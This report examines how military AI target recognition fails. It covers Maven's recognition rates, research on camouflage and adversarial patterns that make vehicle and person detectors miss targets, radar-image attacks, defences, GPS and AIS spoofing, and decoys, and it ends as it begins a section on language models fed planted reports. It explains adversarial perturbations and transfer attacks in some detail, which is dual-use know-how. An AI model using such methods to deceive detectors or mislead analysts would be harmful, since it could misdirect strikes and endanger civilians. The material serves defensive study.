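A soldier who checks only the software's marks cannot recover the tanks it missed. If Maven marks 60 of 100 tanks and the soldier recognises 84 percent of those, the soldier will identify about 50, compared with 84 if the soldier had searched every picture. The true number is probably between 50 and 60, since the tanks Maven finds are likely to be easier to recognise. But nobody can search every picture. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point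 writes that algorithms can exceed people in the scale of what they identify, but not necessarily in accuracy. Algorithms also sometimes find what people miss. Kraus writes that during a US raid in Maven's early days, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Retraining can repair some of these losses quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite pictures, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find vehicles in the long column heading for Kyiv. The models also handled damaged vehicles badly, such as Russian tanks with their turrets blown off. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click,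 destroy*, and an army can't collect that many pictures of a new kind of wreck before it appears.

Newer claims, including those in CSIS's 2026 explainer, give no recognition rates. NGA, the agency that produced Maven's vision models, has an undated page titled *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that lists among its achievements improving them to "meet or exceed" human performance, but it is unclear whether they already do. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that target recognition aboard drones "has not been successful". Models given data on Chinese ships sometimes recognised a destroyer. Late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone also held the effort back.

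In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven made targeting in Somalia more accurate overall.

### Vehicles under branches, nets and other camouflage

Crews have long camouflaged their vehicles to hide them from aircraft, usually without trying to fool software. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a September 2026 study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues measured how much this ordinary camouflage impairs a detector. They trained an open detector called GroundingDINO on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage, 24 for each of 15 vehicle types.

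The researchers had pictures of camouflaged vehicles for only seven of the 15 types, among them the American M1A2, the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90. The test therefore compared 190 pictures of these seven types without camouflage with 303 pictures of them under camouflage: 93 with branches and other foliage, 141 with nets, and 69 with multi-spectral coverings, which armies use to hide from infrared sensors and radar as well as from the eye. The multi-spectral pictures covered four types of vehicle.

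The detector scored 86.6 mAP on the uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. Foliage and nets lowered the score most because they break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral camouflage lowered it less because it changes the surface but leaves the shape mostly visible, though part of the difference could come from testing fewer types.

Most of the pictures are close-ups taken from the ground, so finding the vehicle was easy. Identifying its type was hard because six of the seven types have a gun barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks. In battle, confusing a Leopard 2 with a T-90 could mean mistaking an ally's tank for an enemy's.

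Stein and colleagues then tested whether AI-edited pictures could make up for missing ones. They used two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add camouflage to the training photographs, producing 1,080 new pictures. For comparison, they also covered the vehicles with plain black bars. Except where noted, the detectors in the table were trained on three real pictures for every altered one. Each score is the average of three training runs.

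| Added training pictures | Uncovered | All camouflage | Foliage | Nets | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, adapted with real examples | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| The same, half of the pictures altered | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

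Adding Qwen's pictures to the training data restored 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points, or 44 percent. Adding black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, restored 19 percent, so part of the gain came just from training on partly hidden vehicles. None of these additions noticeably reduced performance on uncovered vehicles.

Unrealistic pictures could make detection worse. Neither editing model could draw multi-spectral camouflage from a written description, and their attempts lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9 and 66.5. After the researchers adapted Qwen with just 14 real examples, the score rose to 76.5, but the runs varied by more than six points, so the gain over 75.4 may be due to chance. The score of 79.8 with a larger share of altered pictures is more convincing, but it came with a lower score on foliage and nets. A detector trained only on Flux's pictures scored only 28.4 on uncovered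 vehicles because it had learned the quirks of the editing program. Removing the roughly one picture in ten that people judged faulty made no meaningful difference.

Camouflage may not account for the whole 29.8-point drop, because the covered and uncovered vehicles appear in different photographs, which can also differ in angle, light and background. The researchers highlighted the mix with one altered picture in four because it did best in these tests, so the gain on new pictures may be smaller. With half the pictures altered, Qwen's overall score was 61.5 instead of 69.9. All the results come from one detector.

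### How a small deliberate change alters the result

An adversarial example exploits the detector's sensitivities. Yan and Yin (2025) explain the effect with an approximation in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a survey of research for self-driving cars. For a small enough change to a picture, the model's score changes by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's change multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it.

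Such a sum can grow large because a picture contains so many values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. In the warehouse example from earlier, the raw scores were 4 for "warehouse" and 1 for "barracks", a gap of 3. Suppose that taking one value all the way from dark to bright would move the gap by 0.01 on average, and that every value changes by one brightness step out of 255. If all the effects push the same way, the gap moves by

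150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

and "barracks" wins by 2.9. If the steps go up and down at random, most of the effects cancel and the gap typically moves by about 0.015. This is why a model can cope with ordinary sensor noise and still fail on a deliberate change that nobody can see.

An attacker who knows the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each value in the image. Without that knowledge, the attacker can develop the change on a different model and hope it also works on the target. Yan and Yin call this a transfer attack, and it often works because models trained on similar pictures depend on similar features.

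A deceptive pattern has to work under more varied conditions when it is painted or printed on a real object than when it is added to an image file. At twice the distance, a vehicle covers a quarter as many pixels, and fine detail merges. Turning the vehicle hides part of the pattern and stretches the rest. Sunset shifts every colour, and the printer may not have reproduced the colours exactly. The pattern relies on thousands of small effects lining up, and each of these differences disturbs that alignment. A pattern for outdoor use therefore has to be larger and bolder, which makes it easier for people to notice.

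### Vehicles and people seen from above

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of hiding vehicles from detectors. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, worked with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. They used aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand, in which each pixel covers 12.5 cm of ground. They digitally altered the whole car so that it resembled its surroundings and also lowered a detector's confidence. They tested this against two older approaches, faint noise over the car and small conspicuous patches on it. The table gives AP50 for two widely used detectors, with results for two methods of each older kind.

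| Change to the car | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Faint noise | 83.5 and 98.0 | 82.8 and 97.5 |
| Patches | 89.2 and 96.5 | 88.6 and 88.7 |
| Whole car recoloured | 22.9 | 12.4 |

The noise and the patches had modest effects. Fang and colleagues note that object detectors generally resist tiny changes better than programs that only classify a whole picture. Recolouring the whole car was far more effective, and it also worked on models that the researchers had not used to design it. Cars recoloured to fool Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv8's score from 95.4 to 19.3. Multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, correctly judged whether a vehicle was present 96.3 percent of the time before the recolouring and 10.7 percent after it. On ground-level photographs from the public COCO collection, recolouring reduced Faster R-CNN's score from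 85.6 to about 16.

These results come from edited pictures, and some of the effect may be plain camouflage, since a car the colour of a field is harder for anyone to see. For a physical test, the team 3D-printed small models, projected the colours onto them and photographed them with a smartphone. The detector's confidence dropped clearly, but this indoor test avoided most of what makes outdoor camouflage difficult, including dust, weather and movement. The accompanying study asked human viewers which method's colours best matched the surroundings, but didn't test whether they would overlook the car.

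Camouflage clothing has to work on a body that bends and turns. In *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers in China designed patterned clothes to hide a person from drones and tested them on eight detectors, mostly in computer-generated views. They counted a success when the detector did not find the person with at least 50 percent confidence. Patterns developed against Faster R-CNN succeeded 93.0 percent of the time on that detector, 66.1 percent on YOLOv8 and 40.3 percent on the older YOLOv3. Patterns developed against YOLOv8 did worse, with success rates ranging from 13.6 percent (on YOLOv9) to 78.7 percent. In this second set of tests, an earlier method beat theirs on five of the eight detectors, although Yan and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than earlier ones.

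When the researchers left changes in distance out of the design process, success against Faster R-CNN fell from 93.0 to 59.0 percent. The simulated cameras looked down at angles of only 2 to 18 degrees, so they represented the view from a drone low on the horizon but not from one hovering overhead.

The team printed a pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, filmed one person outdoors from a drone, and reported that the clothes kept hiding the person as the pose, angle and distance changed. They scored each video frame separately, although a real drone has many chances to detect someone. If each frame had an independent 93 percent chance of missing the person, the chance of all 25 frames in one second missing them would be only 16 percent. But successive frames are far from independent, which helps the person hide, and a tracking program that ignores a detection unless several frames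 confirm it also helps.

All these experiments made a detector miss a vehicle or a person. Making a detector identify a harmless object as a target would be more dangerous for civilians, but hiding a car does not prove that the same method could make a detector classify a bus as a tank.

### Radar images

Radar provides its own illumination, so it works at night, and it also works through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path into a picture. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where its metal corners reflect the signal back, and the cluster changes with the direction of view. Fog and paint have little effect on the image, but adding a reflector or turning the turret can change it a lot.

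Most research uses MSTAR, a collection of radar pictures that a US military programme made in the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, most of them Soviet. Chen and colleagues reported 99 percent accuracy on it in 2016. In the standard test, however, the radar looks down at 17 degrees in the training pictures and 15 in the test pictures, a much smaller change than a war would bring.

Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, fooled models trained on MSTAR by adding simulated echoes to radar images. Earlier attacks had changed pixels in ways that real objects might not produce. Peng and colleagues used only echoes that simple physical shapes could return, and these survived radar processing better than pixel changes did. A model trained on the altered images resisted them better. The experiment was done entirely on a computer,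 with no reflectors placed on vehicles. A physical reflector would have to return the right echo at whatever viewing angle the radar's operator chose.

### How well defences work

Varied training data have the best record. The TNO result supports this, as does a comparison summarised in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), in which training on bad-weather pictures generally helped more than cleaning up a picture before detection. The same paper cites a test on real bad weather in which using several video frames together helped to find small objects. The weakness of varied training is that somebody has to know what to vary. The TNO researchers knew that the vehicles would wear foliage, nets or multi-spectral coverings, but an enemy can choose a covering that nobody included in the training data. Training pictures that showed the wrong thing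 also made the TNO results worse.

Adversarial training applies the same idea to deliberate attacks. Engineers generate altered pictures during training and teach the model to label them correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) reports a test of this method on small photographs of ten everyday categories. An ordinary model correctly labelled 95.2 percent of clean pictures and 3.5 percent of altered ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on altered pictures to 45.8 percent but lowered it on clean ones to 87.3 percent. The protection applies mainly to the kind of change used in training, which in this test was an invisible shift in each pixel.

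A method called randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The program labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the size of the change that cannot alter this answer:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Here σ is the strength of the added noise, pA and pB are the shares of copies that get the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. R measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, which each run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.64. Turning one black pixel white is a change of √3, or 1.73. The guarantee covers a faint change across the whole picture, but R is far too small to cover a net over a tank.

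Combining different kinds of sensor can help, because a net that hides a tank's outline may not hide the heat of its engine. The fog paper cites an experiment in which combining sensors improved detection in weather absent from the model's training data. The benefit depends on the sensors failing at different times. If two sensors each miss 30 percent of vehicles independently, together they miss 9 percent, but they still miss 30 percent if both fail on the same vehicles. Multi-spectral camouflage is designed to cause such shared failures. An army that accepts a detection from either sensor also gets the false alarms of both.

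A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When the model refused about 40 percent of the pictures, the method guaranteed, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the right label would be missing from the model's five best guesses for at most 2 percent of the rest. At that rate, people would have to examine 400 of 1,000 proposed targets themselves. The guarantee also weakens under distribution shift, when an army most needs the refusals. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) found the same weakness in confidence scores. Refusal doesn't help against the recoloured cars, because a detector that mistakes a car for background reports nothing for anyone to check.

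Defences against deliberate attacks have often failed once an attacker knew about them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences in 2018 and broke six completely and one partly. Testers who use only old attacks therefore cannot learn much about how a defence would fare against an enemy who has captured the equipment and can study it.

### From public pictures to fielded systems

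Simulated scenes let researchers change only the weather, which is rarely possible with real photographs, but testing on them can make a detector look better than it is. *SimD3* trained one YOLO model on a mixture of simulated and real pictures of drones. The model found 81 percent of the drones in a mixed test set, but only 58 percent in the real pictures alone. Simulated pictures can still be useful for training. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained a model entirely on simulated radar pictures and, after several refinements, reached more than 95 percent accuracy on real ones.

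Public collections of military images leave out much of what an army would encounter. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and Chowdhury (2026) simulated thermal, night and low-visibility views because their drone photographs lacked varied conditions. A simulated thermal image can have the right grey tones, but it doesn't record which engines are warm, so tests on such images can't establish how well a system using a real infrared camera would detect a recently driven truck.

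Test pictures also tend to contain the object the detector is looking for. Each aerial picture in Fang and colleagues' test covered a square of ground 14 m across with a car in it, so a high score doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on empty ground. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres covers about 51,000 such squares, and nearly all may be empty. At one false alarm per 1,000 squares, a search for a single tank would produce about 51 false alarms.

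Fielded military systems could do better than these experiments suggest, because they have more training pictures than the TNO detector's 360, often better cameras, and people who check the marks. They could also do worse, because their opponents have more time and a stronger motive than a university laboratory and can watch which vehicles get hit. Attacks made for one civilian detector can also fool others, so a military detector plausibly shares some of their weaknesses, but no public test shows it.

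An army could measure much of this by parking its own vehicles under nets and snow, in terrain the software's developers had never used, and flying drones over them. With 100 independent sightings, it would know the software's recognition rate under those conditions to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish a 30 percent rate from a 60 percent one before anyone relied on the software in winter.

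## Decoys and false signals observed in current wars

Armies in Ukraine and around the Gulf have tried to mislead each other with fake satellite signals, invented ships, inflatable tanks and painted trucks. Outsiders can record a false signal on their own receivers and photograph a decoy from a satellite, but they seldom learn whether either one fooled the enemy.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

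A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position and the time from satellite signals, such as those of GPS. A jammer drowns these signals in noise, so the receiver cannot calculate its position. A spoofer sends a stronger counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, according to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026). Russian operators first jam a drone's receiver, which then searches for any signal it can find, and then send it a false one, according to a British Telegraph article summarised in Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*.

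Interfering with GPS doesn't take much power. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and signal strength falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 100 km from a receiver therefore produces a signal 40,000 times stronger than one from a satellite of equal power.

A spoofed drone's position looks normal, so neither the software nor the operator has an obvious reason to react. If the drone lost its signal instead, it could at least turn back or switch to another way of navigating.

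The clearest recent examples are Ukrainian drones that set out for Russian oil ports near St Petersburg and ended up in NATO countries. In March 2026, three crashed in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, one of them on a power station's chimney. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, named Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause. In May, a drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot, and a Romanian F-16 shot another down over Estonia. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister resigned within days of each other, Meduza (2026) reports. At least four more drones strayed into the Baltic states during one night in November, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

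Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports that Kyiv and the Baltic governments have confirmed that most of the drones were Ukrainian, although this is awkward for Kyiv to admit. Outside researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado have confirmed part of the cause, tracing interference in the Baltic to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

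The claim that Russia steers the drones into NATO airspace on purpose is much weaker. It comes from Ukrainian and Lithuanian ministers, and a transmitter's location does not show its operator's aim. A spoofer used to protect an oil port could divert drones into NATO airspace unintentionally. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, attributes the incursions to Russia's air defences and points out that only a small number of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia have strayed.

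Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 km. The reach depends on the receiver's height, because these signals travel almost in straight lines and the curve of the earth blocks them. With both heights in metres, the limit in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

The radio horizon for a transmitter 50 m up is 441 km to an airliner at 10,000 m, close to the Lithuanian figure, but only 87 km to a drone at 200 m. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* blames units in Kaliningrad for drones that flew towards Finland, but the Gulf of Finland is more than 500 km from Kaliningrad. Either those drones went off course much earlier or other transmitters misled them.

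The source of even a large disturbance can remain in dispute. GPS failed over much of northern Europe in November 2026. A Danish naval officer named Russia as the main suspect for the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst blamed a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*).

### From a false position to a false target record

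Suppose a spoofer shifts every reported position 3 km to the east. A drone flying to our warehouse by satellite navigation will stop 3 km west of it, because that is where its receiver shows the warehouse's coordinates. This fits Mediafax's account, in which Ukrainian drones receive false positions deep inside Russia and turn west.

If the drone films a rocket truck, the error goes the other way. The software locates the truck by adding the measured distance and direction to the drone's own false position, so the targeting system records the truck 3 km east of where it stands, even if the vision model labels it correctly. A gun crew that knows its own true position would then fire 3 km east of the truck. But a second drone receiving the same false signal would hit the truck, because its own error cancels the first. The operators could take that hit as proof that the coordinates are correct.

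Some spoofers give every receiver the same position instead. Two drones 10 km apart then seem to be in one place. If each films a different truck, fusion software may merge the two trucks into a single track that appears to have two sources.

A database keeps the false location after the spoofing transmitter is switched off. Staff could find such entries only if they knew which drone supplied each location and whether anyone was spoofing along its route at the time. Mediafax reports that Russia also broadcasts dates that are years or decades wrong, which can crash a drone's software. An error of a few minutes would be harder to notice and would put the wrong time on every picture the drone took.

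Reports from the Baltic document only the first of these errors, drones that went astray. The rest follows from the geometry.

### False ships

Most large ships on international voyages carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio that broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course so that other ships can avoid it. Windward's *Beyond AIS* explains that anyone can transmit any name and position because the system cannot verify the sender.

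A ship's AIS position can be false because someone spoofed the GPS receiver that feeds the AIS or fabricated the AIS message itself. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) found both in one tanker's signals from July 2025: 33 minutes of outside interference, during which the ship seemed to circle at an Iranian oil terminal, and a very likely deliberate falsification that lasted until 9 July.

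The best-documented invented signals date from shortly before the full-scale war in Ukraine. In February 2021 nine Swedish naval ships appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts found a technical pattern in these messages that genuine ones lacked, then found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

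Satellite images covered the reported positions of 15 of those vessels, from seven countries, at the reported times, and none of the 15 was there. The analysts also checked images of the same ships from times when their messages looked normal, and the ship was there every time. This evidence is unusually strong because the satellites don't depend on AIS. If the 15 were a random sample, we could be 95 percent confident that at least 82 percent of the suspected vessels had false tracks. Nobody has established who created the false tracks.

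On 18 and 19 June 2021, false AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender heading to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed it docked in Odesa. Four days later the ship did sail past Crimea, and Russian forces claim to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path.

Around the Gulf, the main problem has been real ships appearing in the wrong places. The day after the US and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Windward's *Widespread GPS Jamming Hits 1,000-plus Ships in the Middle East* counted more than 1,100 affected vessels, some of which appeared to be at an airport or a nuclear power plant. By 7 March the company counted more than 1,650. Windward had already measured interference affecting an average of 972 ships a day during the fighting of June 2025.

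Windward sells ship-tracking intelligence and profits from concern about raw AIS data, but others found the same problem. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* cites a parallel assessment that also arrived at about 1,100 ships. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant shipping in the region, used a stricter test and so counted fewer ships. Its 15 March advisory reported several hundred large commercial vessels with apparent speeds above 30 knots (JMIC, 2026). Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, is "quite certain" that Iran sent the signals, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, but this is his inference and AIS data cannot confirm it.

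A speed check catches crude errors. DefenseMirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* describes a tanker near Dubai that reported a speed of 102.2 knots, when ships of its type usually sail at about 16. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March ships seemed to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Tracks like these can pass the check if their speeds are plausible.

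*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It looks for impossible jumps in ships' reported positions, then keeps only cases in which at least two ships jump from the same area, about 10 km across, to points within about 10 m of each other. Between December 2025 and February 2026, it repeatedly found such clusters near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk, Haifa and Russia's Black Sea ports. It also flagged Amsterdam almost daily, probably because of faulty data. The rule cannot detect an attack on a single ship.

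False positions also create false events. In the months after the war began, Windward recorded 3.35 million ship-to-ship meetings that never happened, 356,773 of them on 20 March. Relatively few ships can produce such numbers, because n ships that all appear at one point form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 845 ships are enough for about 356,600 meetings. Smugglers transfer sanctioned oil at sea, so a false meeting in a database can make an innocent tanker look suspicious long after the interference has stopped.

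Attackers have used false AIS echoes near a ship's course to make it turn or change speed, according to *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) by the shipping association BIMCO. JMIC advised merchant ships in the eastern Mediterranean to stay 30 nautical miles from naval vessels because of the high risk that a warship would misidentify them.

### Inflatable tanks, tyres and painted trucks

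| Deception | What it imitates or hides | Sensor it addresses | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable aircraft, tanks and launchers | The shape and, in some models, the heat and radio signals of real ones | Cameras, thermal cameras, radar | The signatures are the makers' claims; no reliable count of wasted weapons |
| Wooden replicas | The shape of real equipment | Drone cameras | No reliable count of wasted weapons |
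| Heated shelters | Vehicles hidden inside | Thermal cameras | Makers advertise them; use and effect unclear |
| Silhouettes painted on airfields | Aircraft seen from above | Cameras and missile seekers | Satellites show the paint, not its effect |
| Tyres on bombers | Hide the aircraft's outline and heat pattern | Seekers that compare images | Satellites show the tyres, not their effect |
| Striped trucks | Hide the truck's usual appearance | Ordinary cameras | Photographs show the paint; the two sides' comments are sceptical |
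| Mannequins at mock gun posts | Anti-drone crews | Drone cameras | No reliable data |
| Decoy drones | Attack drones | Air-defence radars and crews | Both sides use them; success rates unknown |

Russia buys inflatable replicas from Chinese makers, some for only a few hundred dollars each, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), which relays a Telegraph investigation. Ukraine builds replicas from wood and other cheap materials. The scale of the trade is unclear. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* reports $121.8 million of Russian imports under the relevant customs heading, which also covers camping and sports goods.

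Decoys can be useful even if analysts recognise most of them, because the analysts have to examine every one. Suppose an army hides 100 real launchers among 200 decoys, and the enemy's analysts judge 90 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the decoys to be real. The enemy will attack 90 launchers and 20 decoys, wasting 18 percent of its strikes. With 1,000 decoys, it will attack 100 decoys and the same 90 launchers, so the wasted share rises to 53 percent even though the analysts are just as accurate.

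Sophisticated opponents may be harder to fool. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 alone would convince nobody, because a decoy also has to copy the activity around a real aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes him and describes the car tyres that Russian crews began to lay on their bombers in 2023.

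At about that time Ukraine was introducing missiles with infrared seekers, which compare the scene below with stored images of the target, and tyres laid on an aircraft change that scene. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The War Zone took this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. But Moore was giving a general example and named no missile or test, so her remark supports the idea that tyres can confuse a model but does not show that they ever saved a bomber.

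In a newer case, pictures appeared around the end of May 2026 of Russian trucks painted with white stripes or leaf-like swirls, as Ukrainian drones hunted supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, notes that the paint makes a truck more conspicuous to people and may do little against infrared cameras. A Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, that it would not protect the trucks. He has an interest in saying so, but a pro-Russian channel was also doubtful, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026). The laboratory tests of recoloured cars make some effect plausible, but those colours were calculated to fool a detector, while the stripes may be guesswork.

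By November, Russian troops were placing uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns along supply roads. The mannequins are probably meant to fool drones with machine vision, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. Russia and Ukraine also both send cheap decoy drones ahead of armed ones so that air defences fire too early. Two Ukrainian military sources confirmed to Euromaidan Press that Ukraine does this, in *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* (2025).

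### Navigation without satellites and checks between sensors

Some Ukrainian drones now navigate by camera, using software that works out their position by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Mediafax credits such drones with attacks almost 500 km from their operators, without any radio signal that Russia could jam. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which limits them to about 20 km. Camera navigation is less reliable where snow or shelling has made the stored pictures stale, and over open sea, which has no landmarks.

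Engineers can also use signals that were never meant for navigation. In a US military exercise, a team from Ohio State University used signals from mobile-phone masts to drive a vehicle for nearly 5 km through GPS jamming, with an error of a couple of metres, Scientific American reports. Receivers that use several satellite systems are also harder to fool, and authentication would let them check who sent a signal. But shipowners replace equipment slowly, and Humphreys estimates that many ships' receivers are 15 years out of date. A crew that relies instead on a tablet with a better chip may lose its insurance cover after a collision.

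Combining several kinds of sensor can expose many deceptions, as the satellite pictures did with the invented warships. Windward claims that no adversary can manipulate all sensors coherently. This sales claim is probably too strong, because makers of inflatable launchers already offer single decoys that imitate a real launcher's shape, heat and radio signals.

### Retraining on fresh footage

By 2024 Ukraine had collected 228 years, or about two million hours, of drone video that could be used to train AI, according to Forces News. In March 2026 the defence ministry opened its archive to companies from allied countries, DroneXL (2026) reports. The companies send their code to a secure platform and train their models there without ever receiving the footage, according to UNITED24 Media. The same outlet reports that Vezha, a Ukrainian tool that marks targets in drone video, runs on about 50,000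 video streams and helps to find thousands of potential targets a month.

The ministry has also claimed to detect 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*. That is about 52,000 a month, so the two figures may count different things. Neither figure measures how many of the detections were correct.

Fresh footage helps only if the model can be retrained before the enemy changes the appearance of its equipment again. Humphreys told RFE/RL that a model would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks, after which the Russians could change the paint and make another round of retraining necessary. If they changed it every 30 days and retraining took ten, the model would be up to date two-thirds of the time. Moore gave the example of a model that takes six months to retrain, which would never catch up with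 an enemy who puts something new on the wings the next day.

Nobody has published how quickly models lose value in this war. RFE/RL suggests that the swirls came after the stripes and may show the cycle under way, but Newdick had already described both patterns on 1 June, so they could equally have come from different workshops. The stripes may also end up making trucks easier to find, because a drone could be trained to look for them. Newdick notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck.

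Retraining can also go too far. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy warned in the RFE/RL article that a model trained on military buses should not extend the category to school buses. A model retrained to allow for more disguises will find more disguised military trucks, but it may also mistake more civilian trucks for military ones, since both use these roads.

A model may report high confidence even when it is out of date. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson said the cause was that it had been trained on the wrong data.

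### Whether a person or a model was deceived

Video of a drone hitting an inflatable launcher looks the same whether a vision model marked the target, a pilot chose it on a screen, or an analyst picked it from a satellite picture.

In Ukraine, a person has mostly decided what to attack. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a notice from Humphreys' own group, states that remote operators still fly the drones on the battlefield. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that AI handles parts of the job, such as recognition, tracking and the last stretch of flight. The US-made Hornet drone reportedly goes further, completing the attack by itself after an operator picks a target, which its software may have flagged. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian military innovation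 programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike, but no outsider has checked this.

Makers' claims about their own systems need similar caution. Russia announced in 2023 that its Lancet attack drone had AI, but Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found no real confirmation beyond promotion. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no test data, but his claim is more credible because someone who sells drones has little reason to invent such a low figure.

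The public record of decoys leaves out many of the most informative cases. An army that wasted a missile on a wooden tank may never find out, and if it does, it has reason to keep quiet. The decoy's owner knows about the hit but may also keep quiet so that the enemy continues to be fooled. If the enemy recognises the decoy and its drone flies past, there is usually no footage to publish, and the owner can't tell whether the enemy identified the decoy as fake or never noticed it.

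## Experiments with language models given missing, contradictory or planted reports

Much of the intelligence that reaches a targeting system is text, such as informants' reports, intercepted messages and old target records. Analysts now use large language models to summarise this text and suggest targets or plans. According to press reports, the US military has used Claude within Maven for this. A model given our warehouse's file may write a fluent summary that repeats the entry "rocket store" but leaves out its date.

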